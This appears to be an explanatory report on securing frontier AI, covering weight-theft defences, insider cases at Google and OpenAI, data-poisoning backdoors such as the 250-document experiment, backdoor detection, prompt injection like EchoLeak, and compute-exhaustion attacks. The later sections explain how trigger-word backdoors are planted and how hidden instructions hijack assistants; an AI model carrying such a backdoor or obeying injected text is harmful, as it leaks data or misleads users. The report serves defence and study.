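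Some valuable information is small enough to be stolen quickly despite a bandwidth limit. A link limited to one megabit per second can carry 125,000 bytes each second, enough for a long description of a training method. The limit also does little to prevent distillation, which copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

### A sealed module for the weights

Banks keep important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that use a key on request but never release it. RAND recommends developing a similar device for AI models. It would hold the weights, accept a question and return an answer. It would have no command for reading the weights, so even an administrator with full control of the surrounding server could not copy them.

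Such a device is much harder to build for a model than for a key. A key is tiny, and the module does only simple operations with it. A two-terabyte model is spread over many accelerators that exchange data at high speed, so the sealed part would have to include every accelerator and the links between them.

Thiergart and colleagues would instead give each accelerator its own protection. Data would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt it only after blocking the server's main processor from accessing the chip's memory. The chip would encrypt all data again before sending it out, including to other accelerators. If someone tried to open the chip, it might erase its secrets.

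According to the draft, no current commercial accelerator meets all these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and NVIDIA does not promise that they will withstand physical attack. *TEE.fail* demonstrated a physical attack on Intel and AMD servers, whose makers similarly do not promise protection against such attacks.

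### Why SL5 takes years

New chip features are one reason SL5 takes so long to reach. Engineers have to design them in before the chip goes into production, so a developer that wants them must persuade manufacturers to include them years before it can buy the chips.

The draft standard also sets rules for buildings. Weights and the computers that can reach them may be kept only in rooms whose walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier. The rooms would normally have no windows, and people would enter through two interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. The standard would ban wireless devices and require two authorised people to be present at all times. These rules follow US standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Adding the barriers and shielding to a finished data center would be difficult, so a company has to decide whether to include them before it builds.

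The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. Its first draft therefore covers only the work that has to start early. According to the research programme MATS, the group is now building mock SL5 data centers with leading AI developers.

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether long-distance links can be protected from the most capable state attackers, even with two encryption devices. Without such links, developers might be unable to train one model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange results on disks. The draft suggests they might do this once a day, but calls the idea speculative. It is also unclear whether a company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether it should be allowed to certify its own buildings.

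RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argued that a company could build an SL5 site with proven technology, but this claim covers only sites that run finished models. Such a site would use data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, and formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component does what its designers intended.

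These sites would run fixed software, have few connections and admit hardly anyone. RAND accepts that these restrictions rule out most ordinary uses and recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A training site would be harder to secure this way because researchers constantly change the software. RAND claims that sites with these restrictions can be built today, but the claim has not been tested in practice, since RAND's next recommended step is detailed design and prototyping.

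Companies may not pay for all this by themselves. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, proposes a US national effort to reach SL5. Nevo also co-wrote RAND's original study.

### What developers disclose

Thiergart said in a May 2025 talk that AI developers do not publicly disclose where they are on RAND's scale. She estimated that most leading companies were completing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun work on SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was an informal judgement from someone who works with the companies, and it is now more than a year old.

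A year earlier, RAND had urged developers to prioritise several measures, such as centralising the weights, cutting the number of people with access and hiring outside teams to attack their systems. It said none of the measures was widely used, although a company could introduce all of them within a year.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' committee on China, sought more recent information in letters to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September 2026. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights, and details of their defences. Alper reported the letters for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no replies to Khanna are publicly known.

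Khanna warned that China could steal an advanced model's weights with a single click and wipe out the American lead in AI. That is an exaggeration if the developer limits outgoing data, but it is fair if a copy of the weights is on a laptop or can be sent out over a fast connection.

### The record of theft

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The Meta and Mistral models that RAND counts as leaked left their developers' control in 2023 and early 2024, but a leak is not the same as a break-in. Alper's story, from the autumn of 2026, says few cases of hostile actors stealing weights are known and describes none.

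This record is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. A state that had stolen a model would have reason to use it quietly, and a company that discovered a theft might prefer not to announce it. RAND says that most intrusions by capable groups go undiscovered for years.

### Is strict security worth the cost?

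Some specialists doubt that any company can keep weights it uses every day from a top state determined to steal them. They may be right, and even RAND says only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. No realistic test could settle the question, since a top state can spend far more on one operation than a company would spend on testing its defences. A company also can't keep the weights from its own government, or from soldiers who seize the building.

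This objection is much weaker against SL3 or SL4. Criminals, disgruntled employees and most state groups have fewer resources, and top-priority state operations are rare. Thiergart answers that good security at least means theft takes far more resources. If a state has to use one of its few major operations to steal a model, it may choose another target.

A second complaint is that strict security slows research, and Thiergart partly agrees. She says that dividing information as strictly as US intelligence agencies do would burden AI companies too much, that government clearances take too long, and that engineers would refuse to move to a remote desert site. Many engineers are not US citizens, which makes clearances even harder to get.

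The draft standard applies its strictest rules only to the enclaves, to limit the slowdown in research. Researchers could still test unreviewed code elsewhere on the disconnected network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights. But they would have no outside connection, and a competitor without these rules would probably work faster. RAND's experts varied widely in their estimates of how much faster. The Task Force's plan to prepare now and switch later would postpone most of the slowdown, but the company would have to recognise in time that it needed the protection.

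The value of a stolen model also depends on how good the freely downloadable models are. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI had an open-weight model, Kimi K3, that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. If open models are only months behind the best closed ones, stealing a closed model puts the thief only months ahead of what is freely available.

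One reply is that the gap is small partly because Chinese companies have copied American models through distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted this way. China denies that its developers have used distillation unfairly. If the committee is right, developers that want to keep their lead have to protect their models' answers as well as their weights.

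A short lead also makes delay more useful. If free models catch up in six months, a thief who needs 185 days to remove the weights ends up with a model no better than one anyone can download. This holds only while the lead stays short, and only for models that developers have released. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable models to stay inside the companies, doing AI research. Such a model could be much further ahead of the free ones than public comparisons show.

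Thiergart also argues that a close race gives rivals another reason to break in. A state that already has an equally good model has little need to steal one, but it could still gain by secretly damaging its competitor's.

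## What can an insider do, and what limits the damage?

An insider is someone with authorised access, such as a badge, laptop and password, who uses it to cause harm, willingly or under pressure.

### Different kinds of insider

Some spies for governments or competitors apply for a job to steal secrets, while others agree to help only after years in the job. In 2022 a US court convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. A second former employee, accused of helping the same officials, left the US before prosecutors could charge him.

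An employee may instead take files to a new job or a start-up. They may have been authorized to read the files at work and may have no connection with any government.

Some workers betray their employer only because someone bribes or threatens them. A threatened worker may want to tell the employer, so it helps if staff can report bribe offers and threats without losing their jobs.

Saboteurs want to cause damage rather than steal. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had fired an intern who maliciously interfered with the training of a research model.

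Careless staff can cause harm without meaning to, by talking about work in a restaurant or, like the contractors in Daejeon, moving batteries without cutting the power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists for their study of algorithmic insights. The specialists worried most about human intelligence, which means getting secrets through people. One common technique is elicitation, in which a friendly stranger at a conference steers a conversation until a researcher reveals something useful.

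### What each job gives access to

The damage an insider can do depends largely on the job.

| Job | Usual access | Possible theft | Possible sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Code, experimental results, internal discussions, training jobs | Training methods and unpublished findings | Altered code or training data |
| System administrator | User accounts, storage, scheduler, logs | Weights and whole collections of code | Deleted checkpoints, backups or logs |
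| Technician | Racks, disks, cables, power and cooling equipment | A disk, or data from a hidden device | Stopped pumps, cut power, altered firmware |
| Contractor | The room or system under repair, sometimes by remote connection | Passwords, building plans, equipment | Faulty work, or damage that looks like it |

Contractors are the hardest insiders to check because the operator may not know who they are, especially if one company subcontracts the work, as happened in Daejeon.

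### How Linwei Ding took Google's files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described how to build and run the machines that train models, including Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a specialised network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The charges did not involve model weights.

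Google had guards, cameras, two-factor login and a system that monitored certain transfers out of its network. Ding copied the contents of the files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection but did not explain why. The new PDFs probably no longer had the file names and labels that monitoring software uses to recognise confidential documents.

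Within a month of the first upload, a young Chinese company called Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023, he had also founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about the offer or his company.

Google caught him only in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second account from China. He told an investigator that he had uploaded them as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google did not yet know about the earlier files. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself to investors there as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his access, searched its records of his activity and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one.

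Google also had an alarm for cases where an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another. On three days that December, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his US office while Ding was in China. Google's investigators discovered this from camera footage, and prosecutors did not say whether the alarm had gone off.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he ruled the evidence did not prove Ding knew or intended, when taking the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six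 months, but the judge thought this did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The case is good evidence of how an engineer can get documents out of a well-guarded company. It is much weaker evidence of spying by the Chinese state, although people often cite it as an example of that.

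### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in a San Francisco conference room. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, is accused of bugging the room, but no court has yet tested the accusations against him.

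Prosecutors allege that Alfozan planted the recorder around 28 September. He was not authorised to enter the room, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. The room had no security camera at the time, but other cameras had filmed him near it nearly a dozen times that month, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Prosecutors say a camera filmed him inside the room on 5 October, checking behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

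Investigators also linked him to questions about building and hiding a recorder, which someone had asked a chatbot through an account associated with his wife. They allege that he used an internal OpenAI tool to look up executives' locations and meetings. He was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. In October prosecutors said he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

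By late November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The judge said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," and released him on a $1 million bond.

At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer contained trade-secret material. Engineers handle trade secrets every day, so the significance of that material depends largely on how it got there and who owned the computer. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove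 illusory". The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. A recorder in that room could still have captured any secrets the executives spoke aloud.

### How widely OpenAI shared its code

Several former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the news, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had been warning the company's leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

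Their main example was the "monorepo", a single store that held most of OpenAI's code. Anyone with access could study many projects unrelated to their own work. Its size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search the code quickly. The company also kept much of its research documentation on the code-sharing service GitHub and the workplace messaging service Slack.

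Anyone who takes over one employee's account can read whatever is open to all staff. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels that the whole company could read. That is a weak defence if employees discussed the model there. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Hacktron says they also reached OpenAI's monorepo, a single repository that holds the code for many projects.

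OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security against insiders, criminals and states. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains no model weights or critical details of its models. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Another source said that in August an executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work.

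The critics are anonymous and some of their complaints concern past practice, so their account doesn't establish how open OpenAI is internally today. A year earlier, The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI employees could access only projects they were specifically cleared for. Both accounts could be accurate if the rule covered meetings and project documents but not the shared code.

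### Why insights are harder to protect than weights

A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of model weights for months does little to protect an insight, because an hour of conversation is only about 54 kilobytes of text. An employee can also remember the important part without copying anything.

In a July 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify four properties that affect how hard an idea is to protect. A short idea is easier to steal than a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. An idea that many engineers need for their work is more exposed than one known to a small team. The other two properties are where the idea is recorded and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard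 phone call.

Stolen weights give the thief one model that works immediately, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Applying the method requires chips, data and engineers, but a thief without them could still sell it to someone who has them.

The study lists 44 attack vectors, in the same nine categories as the 38 that RAND lists for stealing weights. Six are new: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, elicitation, approaches through former employees, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals insights. Overhearing a conversation may be enough to steal an insight, whereas someone who overhears a password still has to take other steps to get the weights.

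The specialists thought that even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. These attacks work mainly because the defender has made mistakes. The ratings are limited because each specialist judged only whether a method was feasible or not, and RAND added up the answers and converted them to a five-point scale.

RAND then defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures from all lower levels and from the matching level for weights.

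| Level | Examples of added measures | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection, private AI systems for internal tests | Slight |
| ISL2 | Encrypted devices, sensitive research shared only with teams that need it, exit procedures | Slight |
| ISL3 | Formal project groups, labelled documents, no personal devices or removable storage, screening of new staff | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Isolated networks, two-person access, soundproof rooms, strict travel rules, reporting of relationships | Major |
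| ISL5 | Government-style clearances, no remote work, nobody in two top-secret groups, living quarters on site | Extreme |

A code repository that lets every programmer see most projects would not meet even ISL2. ISL5 would require researchers to live and work under rules closer to those of a secret weapons programme than a software company. RAND's specialists largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about soundproofing and shielding. Most of those from intelligence agencies considered these measures essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity thought them unnecessary or too expensive.

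### What each control stops, and what it misses

**Least access** means giving people only the access their current task requires. An administrator might get special rights for an hour to repair one storage system instead of holding them permanently. The rule stops a bribed technician from opening research files and limits what a hacker can do with a stolen password. It would not have stopped Ding from reading the files he took, because Google had authorised him to use confidential information about its data centers. An internal AI tool, such as a coding assistant, can also defeat the rule if it can read everything, because it may answer an employee's question with material the employee has no right to see.

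**Two-person approval** stops an administrator from copying weights or deleting every backup alone. RAND requires it for weights at SL3. It fails if the two people conspire, or if the second approves whatever a colleague asks for. The person who scanned Ding's badge did so because Ding asked. The second person therefore has to understand the request and feel free to refuse it. Approval also can't stop someone who has already learned the secret from describing it at home.

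**Separate project groups**, which security specialists call compartments, limit how much one disloyal person can learn. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this the most important protection for insights. At ISL4 each group's data has its own encryption, so a spy who gets hired should be able to reach only one area of research. But AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, and strict separation makes that harder. Executives still have to hear about all the projects, which makes their meeting rooms valuable targets.

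**Logging** records who opened, copied or sent a file. Software can compare these records with a person's usual behaviour and alert security staff to anything unusual. Google used its logs to reconstruct what Ding had done, but only after something else had raised suspicion. Logs also don't capture photographs of a screen or spoken conversations. Administrators may be able to delete the records of their own actions unless a separate team keeps a copy.

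RAND adds two measures at ISL4 that help when the logs contain no sign of wrongdoing. One is compulsory holidays. A scheme that needs constant attention may be discovered when someone else does the job. The other is the canary trap, in which a company plants false details to find out who leaks them. A document with ten places where the author can choose between two wordings has 1,024 possible versions, enough to give every reader in a large department a different one. The trap can identify the source of a leak but can't undo it, and it fails if the leaker paraphrases.

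**Screening** before hiring can expose a false CV or an undisclosed employer, but it can't predict what someone will do years later. Ding had been at Google for three years when Rongshu offered him a job. Repeated checks help, but they rely partly on employees to report outside work and foreign contacts, and Ding reported neither of his companies.

Screening also produces many false alarms because spies are rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies, and its screening check catches four of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest staff. The check would flag about 104 people, 100 of them innocent. The company would need a fair way to investigate them all without driving out good researchers.

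**Exit checks** include closing a departing employee's accounts, recovering their laptop and reminding them of any secrecy agreement. At ISL4, guards also check people for hidden devices whenever they leave a secure work area. Google recovered Ding's laptop the day before he was due to leave, but the files had been in his private account for months. The statement he had signed in December relied entirely on his honesty. A company can do better by reviewing an employee's past file transfers as soon as they resign, though no exit check can remove what the employee remembers.

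### The dispute over vetting and foreign staff

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies are already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. His estimate is unverified, and the article gives no names, incidents or other evidence. The claim is plausible, since states do place spies in companies and RAND says they are difficult to detect. That difficulty also means nobody outside the companies can check his figure.

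Coxon wants compulsory background checks and possibly hiring limits like those in the aerospace and defence industry. He contrasts other AI developers with SpaceXAI, which he says vets its staff strictly because it is a defence contractor. The security case for tougher vetting holds even if his estimate is wrong. One researcher can take an idea that cost millions of dollars to develop, a government can put pressure on citizens abroad through relatives at home, and a company that waits for proof of a spy may find it only after the theft.

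Broad limits on foreign staff would deprive American companies of many AI engineers, since many of those in the United States are not citizens. Engineers the companies reject may go to work for competitors abroad. AI research grew out of universities, where scientists discuss their work openly, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness to attract staff and encourage new ideas. According to The Decoder, employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly have to hand over their passports and can't travel freely abroad. An American company that tried this would probably lose many of its researchers.

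Defence-style hiring rules would probably not have excluded either man in the two recent cases either, because US export rules for military technology generally treat permanent residents like citizens. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, the year before his first upload. Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years and had held a green card since 2020, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. A citizens-only rule would have kept both out, but it would also have excluded a far larger number of honest permanent residents and would do nothing about citizens who take bribes.

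Such rules can also lead to discrimination. US law limits when employers can reject people because of their citizenship status or national origin. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had wrongly used export rules to justify turning away refugees and people with asylum. The department dropped the case in 2025. In 2022 it had ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, after critics said it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. The official who ended it said he had found no bias in the prosecutors' decisions but accepted that the programme had created an impression of bias. Researchers who feel under suspicion because of their origin may also be less willing to tell a security team about a foreign approach.

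A fairer approach is to vet people according to what they can access. Everyone with access to the weights or the most valuable insights would go through the same checks, regardless of nationality, and other staff would face lighter ones. RAND follows this approach in part. At ISL5, it calls for clearances only for specific insights and allows an equivalent check in place of a government clearance, which in the US is normally open only to citizens. The same rules can still affect people differently, since investigators may find it harder to verify someone's past in China or Iran than in California. A company would then have to decide whether to refuse access because of a gap in the records.

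## How are models attacked through their training data and their inputs?

An outsider can attack a model without breaking into the data center or recruiting anyone who works there. Developers train their models on web pages that almost anyone can write, and public AI services accept text from anyone with an account.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Data poisoning means placing corrupted examples in training data to change what a model learns. Attackers often do this to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a phrase that ordinary users would never type.

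A language model learns to predict the next token in its training text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights to make the model slightly better at predicting that text. An attacker can exploit this by publishing web pages in which praise for a certain company always follows a made-up word. Each of these pages in the training data strengthens the link between the word and the praise. The rest of the data does little to weaken that link, because the word appears nowhere else. The finished model behaves normally in tests unless a tester happens to type the word.

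Poisoning training data doesn't require access to the developer's computers, unlike flipping bits in a GPU's memory, which also changes a model's behaviour. Attackers have a second opportunity to poison the data after the main training, when developers fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Outside contractors often supply some of these examples.

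### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, to poison a model, which would make large models very hard to poison. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1 percent is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently, and the others on half or twice that amount. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into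 the data. In total, the researchers trained 72 models, counting repeats.

The researchers chose a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a string of random tokens. They measured perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and considered the attack successful if the trigger raised the score by more than 50.

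The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked on all four sizes of model, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack.

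One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example. The number of separate adjustments to the weights may also matter. In a second experiment, the team took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many of them into the same batch, which meant that fewer adjustments drew on them.

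Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor, and the model still refused when the trigger was missing or slightly different. They found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service.

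### Would it work on a frontier model?

A model with one trillion weights is 77 times as large as the biggest in the experiment. Under the same rule, it would train on 20 trillion tokens, and 250 documents would be about one part in 48 million of its data. The number of documents needed barely changed between 600 million and 13 billion weights, but it may not stay the same at a trillion.

The behaviour was also unusually simple. A backdoor that made a programming assistant add a subtle security flaw only when working for a particular customer might need many more examples, and Souly and colleagues leave that question open. Documents full of random tokens might also fail developers' quality checks on web text. Fluent text containing a false claim would be harder to filter out.

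A planted backdoor has to survive the rest of training, and the researchers did not test this under realistic conditions. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Earlier experiments they cite are inconclusive. In one, gibberish backdoors survived fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion weights. In another, backdoors lasted better in larger models, but they had been planted after the main training.

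Getting the documents into the training data is probably easier than designing a useful backdoor that lasts through later training. The study also cites a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia, which is 0.27 percent of a typical public training dataset. That is almost 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-weight model. Even RAND's weakest class of attacker could publish a few hundred web pages. Designing the backdoor takes much more skill, and the attacker usually can't test it on the developer's model until it is released.

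Defenders have one advantage, which is that the developer can inspect both the training data and the finished model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned documents.

### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

Starting in 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop ways of detecting backdoors. It concentrated on finished models because many organisations use models from other companies and can't see the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

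The teams developed two main methods. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, especially if the tester has similar clean models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour by searching for a small change to the input that produces the same wrong answer in many different cases. If adding one small pattern makes an image classifier label every photograph as a bird, the pattern may be a trigger. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as the models got larger, but it takes far more computing power than weight analysis.

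Triggers are much harder to find in language models. A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has 8 quadrillion possible three-token phrases, and a program that tested a million of them every second would need about 250 years. Practical detectors search more efficiently, but a trigger can also be an abstract topic or the course a conversation takes, and the tester may not know what harmful behaviour to look for. Reese and colleagues conclude that such attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

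Models can also develop triggers that nobody planted. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a model may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut just like a planted backdoor, so it is useful to detect. But detecting it doesn't show whether the model's supplier is careless or hostile.

Methods developed for images often failed on text, and each new type of model required substantial work. Nobody has found a way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance. A company that buys a language model should therefore treat a clean test result as weak evidence, and limit the damage the model could do if the test missed a backdoor.

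### What records of the data's origin can do

Provenance records show where each piece of data came from, when the developer collected it and which models learned from it. If a developer learns that someone poisoned a website in March, good records let it find every page it took from that site and every training run that used those pages. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure by Australian researchers, recommends keeping such records along with an AI bill of materials, which lists the components of an AI system.

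The records don't show whether a page was malicious when the developer collected it, and a checksum only confirms that the page has not changed since. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and outside models it relies on. Content filters also have limits. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which other researchers made a model learn responses to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data.

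Deleting a poisoned page from the dataset doesn't remove what the model learned from it. The surest remedy is to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on that page. If poisoned pages are scattered through the data, the last safe checkpoint may be near the beginning of training, and the developer would lose weeks of computing. Tracking provenance is therefore most practical for the smaller datasets used in fine-tuning, where a company can identify its suppliers, check samples of their work and retrain at a reasonable cost.

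An attacker can also alter the documents that a finished model looks up when it answers, without changing the model's weights. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical electricity company whose AI assistant reads engineering manuals, incident reports and notices from suppliers. Someone who altered one of those sources could lead the assistant to recommend a plausible but unsafe switching operation, and a tired operator might carry it out.

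### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

The altered document might also contain instructions addressed to the model. This is called prompt injection, and it works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

Most programs can keep instructions separate from data. When a bank's website looks up a customer's name, the programmer can tell the database to treat whatever the customer typed as a name and never as a command. A language model receives one long sequence of tokens, which may contain the developer's rules, the user's question and the text of a web page. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train their models to give some parts priority over others. But this priority is a learned tendency, which can fail when the model reads text unlike anything in its training.

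In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering the employee's question, it could follow the instructions and pass confidential information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

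Customers can also inject instructions themselves. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, alleges that the Chinese developer MiniMax injected instructions into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to try to make it treat itself as a MiniMax product. The agencies do not say whether this worked.

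Filters can catch many injections, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stopped 99 percent of attempts, and each attempt was independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. It is safer to assume that some injections will succeed and to restrict what the model can do. Thapa and colleagues recommend narrow permissions, human approval for important actions, and a way to undo mistakes. An assistant that can read email but can't send anything outside the company is much less useful to an attacker, but also less useful to the employee. The danger is greater when the model is an agent that can run code or use accounts.

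### Requests that use up the computers

Some attackers may want only to make the service slow or expensive to run. The computation a request takes depends heavily on the length of the input and the answer, because a language model processes every token of the input and then runs through its weights once for each token of the answer. A short request for a very long answer can therefore take thousands of times as much computation as a short question with a one-word answer.

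Another reason long inputs take so much computation is that, in the standard design, the model compares each token with all the tokens before it. An input of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, while one of 100,000 tokens needs about 5 billion, so 100 times as much text requires 10,000 times as many comparisons. Total computation rises by less than that because the model's other work grows only in proportion to the input's length.

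Memory can run out as well, because the accelerators keep intermediate results for every token until the answer is finished. Suppose these results take up 100 kilobytes per token, and a group of accelerators has 500 gigabytes free after loading the weights. It could handle 5,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens at once, but only 50 conversations of 100,000 tokens. An attacker who kept 50 requests of that length running could make everyone else wait.

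Limiting the number of requests protects an ordinary website but does little against an attacker who sends a few requests that each take a lot of computation. An operator can instead limit the tokens each customer uses, cap the length of inputs and answers, and reserve some capacity for established customers. These caps also affect legitimate users, such as a lawyer analysing a long contract or a programmer working on a large codebase.

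Charging for each token discourages an attacker who has to pay, but not one who uses somebody else's account. An API key is a secret code that links a program's requests to a paying customer's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models, describes criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Someone trying to waste computing capacity could also use a stolen key, and the key's owner might get the bill.

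### Copying a model through its answers

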